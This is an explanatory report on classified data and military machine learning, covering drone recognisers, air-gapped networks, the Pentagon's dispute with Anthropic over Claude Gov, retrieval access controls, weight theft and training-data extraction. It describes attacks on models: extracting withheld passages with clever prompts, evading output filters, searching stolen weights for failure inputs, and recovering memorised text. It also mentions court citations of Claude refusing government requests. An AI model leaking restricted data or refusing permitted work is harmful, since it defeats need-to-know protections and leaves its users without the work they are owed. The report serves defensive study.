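# Classified data and military machine learning: where models may be trained, stored and run

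## How secrecy rules apply to data, models and equipment

Armed forces use machine learning, software that learns from examples, for jobs such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs, sorting intelligence reports or telling a mine from a rock on sonar. The best examples are often classified, meaning that a government has formally marked them because their disclosure would harm national security. Rules on classified information limit who may see it and where anyone may keep it, so they also affect where an armed force may train a model, where it may store the finished model and which machines may run it.

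Suppose an army holds several thousand photographs of an enemy's air-defence launchers, all marked Secret because their sharpness and angle would reveal how a reconnaissance aircraft took them. Engineers use the photographs to train a recogniser, a program that reports whether a camera picture contains a launcher. Commanders want to put the recogniser on small attack drones cheap enough to lose by the dozen, and some of those drones will come down intact on the enemy's side of the front. The enemy could then recover a program made from the Secret photographs, even though the photographs themselves never left a guarded building.

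### The parts of a machine-learning system

The training data for this recogniser are the photographs and the labels that analysts add to them, such as a box drawn around each launcher. Training starts with a network of numbers, called weights, set to arbitrary values. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the network's answer with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network can pick out launchers even in pictures that were not in the training data. The weights and the model's design together determine what the model does. For a small image recogniser, the weights take up a few megabytes and fit on any memory card.

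Using the model on the drone involves two more parts: the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and the live input, a stream of frames from the camera. Running a trained model on new input is called inference, and it does not change the weights. A drone that films a secret site therefore does not add that site to its weights, although the frames may remain in its memory or on its storage card. A computer that runs the model on board the drone, rather than in a data centre, is called an edge device.

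Engineers usually take a model already trained on millions of ordinary photographs and continue its training on a smaller, specialised set, which is called fine-tuning. The long, expensive first stage can use public pictures on almost any computer, and only the short last stage needs Secret ones. From that last stage onwards, the engineers hold weights that secret material has altered.

### Levels, need-to-know and new material made from old

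The main American rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in December 2009. The full text is in *Classified National Security Information* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the system. Only officials with written authority may classify information for the first time, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The expected damage determines the classification level. The Department of Defense's manual for these officials, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), adds examples.

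| Level | Expected harm from disclosure | Examples in the 2025 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Hindrance to policy |
| Secret | Serious damage | Disclosure of significant military plans; compromise of significant technical developments |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Armed aggression against the US or its allies; disclosure of sensitive intelligence sources; loss of life |

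Officials who have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one.

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. An engineer with a Secret clearance who works on sonar, for example, has no right to see the launcher photographs, because the clearance does not establish a need to know. This requirement is hard to reconcile with machine learning because engineers often pool data from many sources to improve accuracy, and a single model may then serve people who have no need to know what most of those sources contain.

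New material that contains classified information from the launcher photographs must be classified too. The order defines derivative classification as including, rewording or "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and marking the new material to match its source. People who do this need no original classification authority, because they are applying an earlier decision. Copying is not derivative classification, so a duplicate of a Secret photograph in a training folder is simply Secret. An analyst's written description of the launcher in that photograph is new material, and the analyst must mark it to match the photograph. Where material draws on several sources, the analyst must list them all and apply the longest period of classification among them. A training set with thousands of images from hundreds of reports therefore requires extensive source records before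 training begins.

Most derivative classification decisions depend on a security classification guide, a document that lists each sensitive element of a programme with its level, the reason for it and a date for declassification. The 2025 manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" in these guides and requires a review of each guide at least once every five years. Its checklist of elements to consider includes accuracy, limitations, failure rates, target data and the signatures by which a sensor identifies an object. Nearly all of these apply to an object-recognition model. An official could classify the model's detection rate against camouflaged launchers as Secret even if engineers had trained it entirely on public pictures, because the figure would help an enemy choose camouflage.

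Under the order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. This is called classification by compilation. One picture of a lorry outside a depot reveals little, but ten thousand such pictures with times and places may reveal how an army supplies its front. Machine learning needs collections like this, so a team that gathers unclassified images in bulk can end up with a classified data set. The Department of Defense requires officials to record compilation decisions in the guide. The checklist in its manual also includes the question of whether artificial intelligence could aggregate data about a capability, because an enemy could use such tools to combine scattered public facts.

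Controlled unclassified information sits below the classified levels. The government must protect it even though its disclosure would not meet the test for classification. Technical drawings of military equipment are a common example. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) puts classified and controlled unclassified information under one programme, and anyone writing a guide must check every unclassified element against a registry of controlled categories. Unclassified parts of the drone system, such as its design files, may therefore still not be allowed on an ordinary commercial server.

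### Storage, guarding and loss

The order requires agencies to control how people use, process, store, reproduce, transmit and destroy classified information. In practice, much of this is physical security. A Pentagon checklist for inspectors, republished by a commercial site as STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), covers areas with equipment on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network. Classified documents, equipment and removable media there must be under the direct control and observation of an authorised person, under guard, or in an approved safe, vault or secure room. The protection must match the highest classification of anything inside, and the checklist places lapses in its most serious category. A U.S. Army page on storage covers construction standards for secure rooms and the combination locks on vault doors. The Department of the Air Force's *Information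 Security Program* (2022) reissues the Pentagon's volume on protecting classified information and makes compliance mandatory.

Classified data that travels between guarded places is normally encrypted using methods approved by the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence and code-making agency. Encryption can also protect a storage card inside a vehicle, but this protection is limited in the drone's case because the computer must decrypt the weights to use them.

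A drone loaded with Secret material can be kept in a locked room until launch, but afterwards nobody guards it and no authorised person holds it. Armed forces have long taken classified radios and weapons into battle, and the order allows for this, although the storage rules, read literally, would keep the drone on the ground. The order requires agencies to make special contingency plans for classified information used in or near hostile areas. Separate anti-tamper rules, meant to hinder an enemy who takes captured equipment apart, apply to the weapon itself.

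A recogniser captured by the enemy would keep its classification level, because the order rules out automatic declassification after an unauthorised disclosure. Under the 2025 manual, the responsible official must immediately re-evaluate that level and may keep it, lower it or, in rare cases, raise it. The official may also declassify the information if further protection has become unrealistic. The same official must assess what the loss means for the rest of the programme and consider countermeasures, which can include changing the system's design. For a type of cheap drone that the enemy captures every week, this procedure would be almost continuous.

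### Hardware that carries information

Officials classify weapons and their parts because of the information that someone could obtain from them, according to *Classification of Military Weapons Information*. A metal part with a revealing shape is, in this respect, like a document. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hosts the account, which draws on a Pentagon handbook of March 1986.

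The principle is almost unchanged in the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, which states that hardware can convey information "as sensitive as the words printed on a piece of paper". An official may classify an item that reveals classified information or that someone could exploit to reveal it. An item is not classified merely because it is part of a classified system. Ordinary commercial parts stay unclassified even when they are critical to a classified weapon, unless the maker has modified them to perform differently. However, the use of a part in a particular system may be classified. The manual gives the example of a common integrated circuit that controls radio frequencies. Anyone can buy the circuit, but its presence in a particular device may reveal which frequencies that device uses.

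Under this principle, parts of the drone that sit millimetres apart can be classified differently. The onboard computer may be a commercial board sold by robotics companies, and is unclassified before installation. Pairing it with a certain infrared camera might reveal which wavelengths the army finds useful against the launchers, and the pairing would then be secret. Once a technician loads the model's weights, the board also holds whatever someone could learn from them. The loaded board is judged by what an enemy could extract from it given enough time, which depends on the enemy's skill as well as the board's contents.

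The 2025 manual and the 1986 handbook both point to a way of keeping hardware unclassified by confining the secret to the accompanying documents. This often works for an engine part, since the factory can lock up the test results and ship the part. The equivalent for a recogniser would be to keep the photographs and accuracy figures locked up and send out only the weights, which is sound only if the weights do not reveal the photographs. The order's definitions, which date from 2009, do not mention trained models, so they leave open whether weights trained on classified data are classified.

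### Impact Levels and air gaps

The practical constraint on training is which computers may hold the data. The Pentagon gives each cloud service, meaning computing that a provider supplies over a network, an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. Four levels are in use. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection and for unclassified data from national security systems. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. Top Secret work goes to separate systems outside this scale. The 2025 manual's table of classification levels also has a row called "Impact Level", but that row grades the severity of damage and is unrelated to cloud services.

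A cloud service's level determines what data its users may put into it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide service for generative AI models, is for use at Level 5 and above. Staff with access at Level 5 could use it on the drone's maintenance schedule but not on the launcher photographs. Fine-tuning on those photographs needs a Level 6 cloud or a separately approved machine in a secure room. The levels apply only to cloud services, so the drone, an edge device, needs its own approval.

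Systems for Secret data are commonly air-gapped, meaning physically separate from the public internet and other outside networks. An air-gapped system can still be large and link many sites, as long as none of its connections leads outside. The separation also applies to administrative documents. The Pentagon's technical library keeps one collection of classification guides on its unclassified network and another on SIPRNet, and it has no collection for Top Secret guides. New software, public models and corrections have to enter an air-gapped system by a controlled transfer, and a model trained on Secret data has to leave by one before it can reach a drone.

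The rules for approving such systems were changing during 2026. In June President Donald Trump ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget to write a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. A week later he re-established the committee under the director of the National Security Agency and told it to set baseline security requirements for all national security systems, according to Hernandez (2026), *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*. On 27 October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud providers get approval to work on classified networks. The study covers physical facilities, vendors' access to customer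 data and the feasibility of a common authorisation, among other subjects, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The inclusion of a common authorisation suggests that organisations do not reliably accept one another's approvals.

### Material from allies

NATO has four classification grades: Cosmic Top Secret, NATO Secret, NATO Confidential and NATO Restricted. The United States has three, and none is equivalent to NATO Restricted, the lowest. Under the executive order, American agencies must protect foreign government information at least as well as the government or organisation that supplied it requires. They may handle it less strictly than American Confidential material if that still meets the requirement, and may then even give it to people without a clearance who need to know it.

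Although foreign information receives equivalent protection, the 2025 manual leaves the authority to classify it with the government or organisation it came from. American officials must presume that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. If half of the launcher photographs came from an ally, American officials could not lower the classification of that half on their own. They would probably have to agree with the ally on how to treat a recogniser trained on the mixture, and the ally might judge the harm from losing the recogniser differently.

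### The October 2026 pilot

These rules depend on people marking information correctly, and the Pentagon's leadership has concluded that they often do not. In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classification. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), which is based on a copy of the memo, he wrote that present procedures lead to "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems", obstruct data exchange between systems, and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". He also blamed them for delays in releasing information to the public, which he said erode trust in the department.

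The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools that the Air Force developed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a first limited deployment is due within 180 days, by early April 2027. The secretary of the Air Force will run the trial, under the oversight of the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security. An Air Force notice to industry in August described an existing process with hundreds of officials who hold original classification authority, outdated software, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

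If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. That could mean either a searchable record of officials' decisions or a program that makes the decisions. Under the executive order, only designated officials can hold original classification authority, so unless a president changes the order, a program could at most draft decisions for them to adopt.

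The technical case for the tools is that they can use context. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees 'big breakthrough' with using AI for declassification* (2024) describes an earlier Pentagon project with the University of Maryland. J.D. Smith, who ran the Pentagon's declassification division, said that older software could not reliably tell a "kiloton of grain" in an agriculture document from a kiloton in a document about nuclear weapons, and that newer language models could. He called the project a proof of concept, which is much weaker evidence than an error rate measured across millions of pages.

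Few people outside the Pentagon dispute the diagnosis. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute a few weeks before the memo, also describes rampant over-classification and a broken system of declassification. Harper is concerned that these problems keep the public and lawmakers from seeing what the government does, while Feinberg is mainly concerned with speed. Over-classification also directly limits machine learning. When someone marks a photograph Secret unnecessarily, only the few Level 6 computers can train on it and only the few engineers with clearances can label it.

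Automation also carries a risk of under-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human mislabelling but might also make mistakes faster, with no one catching a sensitive item before it reached an ally with weaker networks. He also warned that a faster flow of declassified fragments gives an adversary more to piece together, which is known as the compilation problem. A single reference for every classification decision would itself be a sensitive compilation, since the 2025 manual already allows officials to protect unclassified guides because of what they reveal in aggregate. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

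## Language models in the Pentagon's classified data centres

A model that summarises intelligence reports can stay inside a guarded building, unlike a recogniser on a drone. Large language models suit this kind of work because they can summarise, translate and answer questions in ordinary prose. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train them on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The Pentagon can bring a copy of the finished model into a data centre that already holds Secret reports, so it does not have to send the reports to these companies.

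### How a commercial model gets into a classified network

The best-documented case is Anthropic's model, Claude, because a lawsuit between the company and the Pentagon made many details public. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon supplied the computers, Palantir the software that analysts work in, and Anthropic the model. The Pentagon had already accredited the hosting environment at Level 6.

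Anthropic trains its models outside any classified network, largely on computers in the commercial clouds of Amazon and Google. For national-security customers it makes a special version called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Anthropic based the changes on feedback from government users, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) lists among the changes better handling of classified material, better understanding of certain languages and dialects, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. These changes do not require secret documents. Engineers could, for example, use invented reports to train a model not to refuse material marked Secret, though Anthropic's method is not public.

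Someone then has to move a copy of the weights across the air gap. The weights are ordinary files, though those of a large language model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, compared with a few megabytes for the launcher recogniser. The Pentagon does not publish its procedure for moving models. In a typical controlled transfer, technicians copy the files to approved media or send them through a one-way link, scan them for malicious software, and compare digital fingerprints taken before and after the move. Matching fingerprints show that nobody altered the files on the way. Neither check shows how the model will behave, because nobody can work that out by inspecting billions of numbers.

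Inside the network, engineers load the weights into the memory of graphics processors, the chips that do the arithmetic, and connect them to the analysts' software. The people involved need clearances. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting by the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. That clearance covers the company, and the computers are accredited separately. In June 2025 Claude also received accreditation for unclassified work at Levels 4 and 5.

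When a cleared analyst types a question, the software converts the text into numbers, and the processors combine these with the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, does not change the weights. If the analyst pastes in a Secret report, it sits in the processors' memory while they work on the answer, but it leaves no trace in the model that answers the next analyst's question.

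The software around the model may keep a record, however. Chat programs commonly store conversations so that users can return to them, and Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot access the scores. Any stored prompt that contains Secret text is also Secret, so the operators must protect it like other classified files.

A model run in this way does not improve with use. When the company trains a better one, the copy in the classified network stays the same until someone brings in the new weights by the same route and the operators replace the old ones. Its general knowledge also stops at the date when the company collected its training text.

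### What the supplier can still influence

After delivery, the supplier has little control over how the customer uses the model. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The monitor on Claude Gov cannot intervene or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the court's order, these limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

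In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a designation that shuts a supplier out of defence work. The government's written risk assessment relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to its models after delivery. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found in August that Anthropic undisputedly had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

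Anthropic had also challenged a parallel designation, made under a different law, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. On 25 September it upheld this designation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Two of the three judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October,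 and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings conflict on the law, but their accounts of the technology are compatible. An air gap stops a supplier from changing a model remotely, and the customer can test each new version before installing it. Testing covers only the situations that the testers think of, so the customer still depends on the supplier for whatever training put into the weights. Customers depend in the same way on every company that trains a model and delivers new versions.

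### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's company xAI, make leading language models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large clouds that can host other companies' models, and NVIDIA makes most of the processors. The agreements are for "lawful operational use", wording close to the clause that Anthropic had refused.

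The announcement covers networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 7 is not on the published scale. Breaking Defense (2026) calls it a semi-official term, and it presumably refers to systems for material above Secret. A Pentagon spokesperson told the same outlet that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon has agreed to, but weak evidence of how many of these models were running on classified networks that spring.

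The Pentagon also said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil within five months, but staff use that system for unclassified work. Usage figures for the classified networks are not public. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticised the department for a lack of communication with Congress and the public about how it uses AI tools.

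Government versions can also be less useful than the commercial products they come from. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the list of tools approved for unclassified work in August only after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to GenAI.mil's inability to work inside an email inbox or exchange data directly with other programs. This is one person's impression of an unclassified platform. Such connections are probably harder to set up on a classified network, where the operators must approve every link.

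### Keeping documents outside the model

A newly delivered model has not been trained on the latest intelligence reports. The usual way to apply it to those reports is retrieval, in which separate software finds relevant passages and adds them to the user's question.

The software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. It stores the embeddings with the passages, their classification markings and a record of who may see them. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and a passage's embedding d, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are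 unrelated. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

Suppose an imagery analyst and a sonar engineer both ask where the enemy has moved its launchers this month. The software searches the reconnaissance reports for the analyst, who has a need to know, and skips them for the engineer. Both questions go to the same model, but only the analyst's prompt includes passages from the reports. The software must check permissions before it builds the prompt. If it retrieved everything and told the model to withhold certain passages, the engineer might extract them with a cleverly worded question.

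Public accounts of military systems fit this pattern but give few technical details. Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to find and sort satellite images and drone footage, and the system then passes data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Army's Staff Sgt. Star is a simpler, administrative chatbot that answers recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved guidance. The Army developed it in less than three months, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A small group of companies sells the software that lets agencies use off-the-shelf models on confidential data.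 Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market was probably worth about $2 billion, though he has a stake in it.

Retrieval depends on correct markings. The software will hide a report needlessly marked Secret from people who could use it, and will show a sensitive report marked too low to people who should not see it. The faulty markings that Deputy Secretary Feinberg complained about in October would therefore cause faulty answers, at least until the new classification tools correct them.

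Correct markings do not prevent the compilation problem. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a company that sells security software, gave the hypothetical example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system can combine passages retrieved from these sources into an assessment of weaknesses that appears in none of them. Under the executive order on classification, that answer is new material, and someone has to decide how to mark it. Software can apply the highest marking among the retrieved passages, but that marking is too low when the combination is more sensitive than its parts.

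### Training on the documents instead

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the classified documents, so that the information alters the weights. The two approaches differ in who can access a secret and what happens when something changes.

| | Retrieval | Training on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information goes | It stays in the store and enters the prompt when needed | It affects numbers throughout the weights |
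| Who may obtain it | Users with access to the document | Potentially anyone who can query the model |
| Removing a document | Delete it from the store | Retrain from an earlier copy of the model |
| Tracing an answer | The software can cite the passage | Usually impossible to tie to one document |
| Switching to another model | Connect the new model to the same store | Repeat the training |
| Best suited to | Particular facts and recent events | Skills and patterns |

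Retrieval cannot replace fine-tuning for every task. An analyst who has studied thousands of radar images can recognise a launcher under a camouflage net, but giving a novice five similar images does not teach that skill, and the same is broadly true of models. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a particular service's abbreviations and report formats, which would otherwise take up space in every prompt. For a question about yesterday's ship movements, however, retrieval is safer and more accurate, because nobody could retrain a large model every night.

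### Replacing Claude

The removal of Claude was an unplanned test of how easily the Pentagon could change models without moving its data. On 27 February Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and officials kept using Claude to sort intelligence during the war.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, Michael also claimed that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gave no measurements. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using all Anthropic products.

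People familiar with the systems contradicted Michael's statement, telling the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before. Several described it as embedded in Maven. The sources included former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous, and the public record does not settle the matter. In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic had refused, according to Freedom Bunker's repost, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Taken literally, that claim is narrower than the October statement.

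Even on the slower account, the Pentagon replaced a model at the centre of its main intelligence platform in a little over seven months, during a war. The satellite images and reports did not have to move, because they were part of the platform. Queries had left no data in Claude's weights for the Pentagon to recover or erase. Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so it could not have switched them off during the dispute. Amodei, its chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help with the removal.

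The delay came from what people had built around the model. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal showed these systems are "not just plug and play". Users write prompts that suit one model, and other programs are written to read its answers in a certain form. A replacement can also make different mistakes, so engineers have to repeat their tests. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on Maven's data, it would also have had to repeat that training on each replacement and keep or destroy the old weights, which would have combined its secrets with Anthropic's technology.

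Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The May announcement also contained a promise to prevent dependence on one vendor. Having several suppliers makes each one cheaper to replace, provided the valuable information stays outside the models.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. This was the first known sign that makers of large language models might do so, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

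Under the plan, training would take place in an accredited data centre, where engineers would pair a copy of the company's model with the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using anything classified, the Pentagon would test how well models perform when trained on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Training on classified data would probably let the models give more accurate and detailed answers about events that are not public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Both summaries rest on the same report, so neither independently confirms it.

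The arrangement would keep raw data away from the company, but it leaves the status of the trained model unsettled. Press accounts mention ownership of the data but not of the trained weights. The company would want to protect its model's design and original weights, and the Pentagon could not let the altered copy leave the classified network. The copy would probably stay in the accredited centre for good, and the company could not use the results of the training to improve its commercial products.

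As of late November 2026, there was no public confirmation that training on classified data had begun or that the unclassified trial had taken place. The May agreements are about deploying models, and the Pentagon's announcement does not mention training. The most relevant later step is Michael's October study of commercial AI on classified networks, which MeriTalk reports is due to start by 26 November and last up to 12 months. It is meant to cover vendors' access to customer data and how the department should manage its AI models. The Pentagon would need answers on both before outside companies could routinely train models on those networks, so large-scale training there seems unlikely before late 2027, though a small secret trial is possible.

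### Users without a need to know

Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the main danger lay inside the government. A model trained on classified information might reveal it to any user, including people with no need to know. A sealed data centre does not prevent this, because those users already have access to it. For example, if a shared model were trained on reports that name an informant, an officer in an unrelated department who had a valid Secret clearance and no intention of prying might receive the name after asking about the informant's city.

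The strictest option is to limit a model to people who are allowed to see all of its training data. This fits the existing rules, but a model trained on many sources could have very few permitted users.

Engineers could instead train a separate model for each combination of data that users may access. With 10 restricted collections, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. Few of these would occur in practice, but even 30 versions of a large model would be expensive to train, test and update.

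Small add-on files could reduce this cost. In *LoRA* (2021), Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a widely used method in which engineers freeze the original weights and train two thin tables of numbers whose product adjusts them. A square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 have about 131,000 between them, or less than 1 per cent as many. An armed force could keep one shared model and a separate add-on for each restricted collection, loaded only for people entitled to that collection. This would be harder for users with access to several collections, because add-ons trained separately do not always work well together.

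Another answer is to train the model on skills, such as recognising vehicles in satellite images, after removing names and other particular facts from the training data. The model would retrieve those facts from a separate store with access controls. The planned trial on commercial images would test the training part of this approach. However, removing every sensitive detail from a large collection is hard, and some skills are themselves sensitive, because a model that recognises a well-hidden launcher has learned which features reveal it.

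Filters that block answers containing secrets are the weakest protection when used alone. A filter has to recognise the secret in any wording, and users can ask for it in pieces or in another language. How strong the protection needs to be depends on how readily trained models reproduce their training data, which researchers have measured in non-military models.

### Theft from a data centre

Model weights can be stolen even from a guarded building, by an intruder on the network or by someone who works there. The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The report, written mainly for AI companies, identifies 38 ways an attacker could steal a model and defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

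| Security level | Attacker | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 experts for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts for years, up to $1 billion |

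Nevo and colleagues considered Level 5 out of reach for companies at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. For the longer term, they proposed, among other measures, completely isolated networks for work on weights and physical limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Classified data centres already have some of the necessary protections, such as isolation, guards and cleared staff. They do not automatically reach Level 5, because a state could still recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a valid clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks, including SIPRNet, onto ordinary rewritable discs.

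The size of a large language model gives it some protection from theft. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a thief who could send out 10 million bits per second undetected would need a little over nine days. A five-megabyte recogniser would take four seconds at the same rate. Anthropic applied this principle in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security measures, including early controls on the rate at which data leaves its systems. Rate limits do not stop an insider with a portable drive, so classified facilities also control removable media.

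The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, so that they can resist attacks by the most capable foreign states.

A thief's gain would depend on whether the Pentagon had trained the model on classified data. A stolen copy of an ordinary commercial model would be a serious loss to the company but would contain no Pentagon secrets, and a foreign agency might find it easier to steal the original from the company's offices. Either copy would let the agency search for inputs that make the model fail and then use them against the military version. If the Pentagon had trained the model on classified reports, the thief could also question it about them for as long as they liked, without the data centre's access controls.

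## What a trained model reveals about its training data

A thief who copies a model's weights does not get its training data, but may still learn a good deal about it. Sometimes the thief can recover a training record word for word, such as a sentence from a Secret report. A thief who already holds a record may be able to confirm that the model was trained on it. The thief can also study what the model can do, for instance which vehicles a recogniser detects and how much camouflage defeats it. Researchers have measured in detail how well records can be recovered or confirmed, but almost entirely on public models and public text, so applying their figures to a military model involves some guesswork.

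### Recovering text word for word

Training pushes a language model to give a high probability to each next word in its training text. The surest way to do this for any one passage is to store the passage in the weights, which researchers call memorisation. Many researchers once expected large models to memorise almost nothing, because the models process an enormous body of text only a few times in training and do about as well on new text as on their training text.

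In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated many text samples and looked for ones to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability, for example by comparing its probability for a sample with that of a second language model. Ordinary prose gets a high probability from both models, so a passage that gets one only from GPT-2 probably came from its training data. The researchers tried 18 versions of the method and took 100 candidates from each. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 of the 1,800 candidates were exact training text, including one that contained a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the recovered passages had appeared in only one training document.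 The researchers only queried the model and did not look at its weights.

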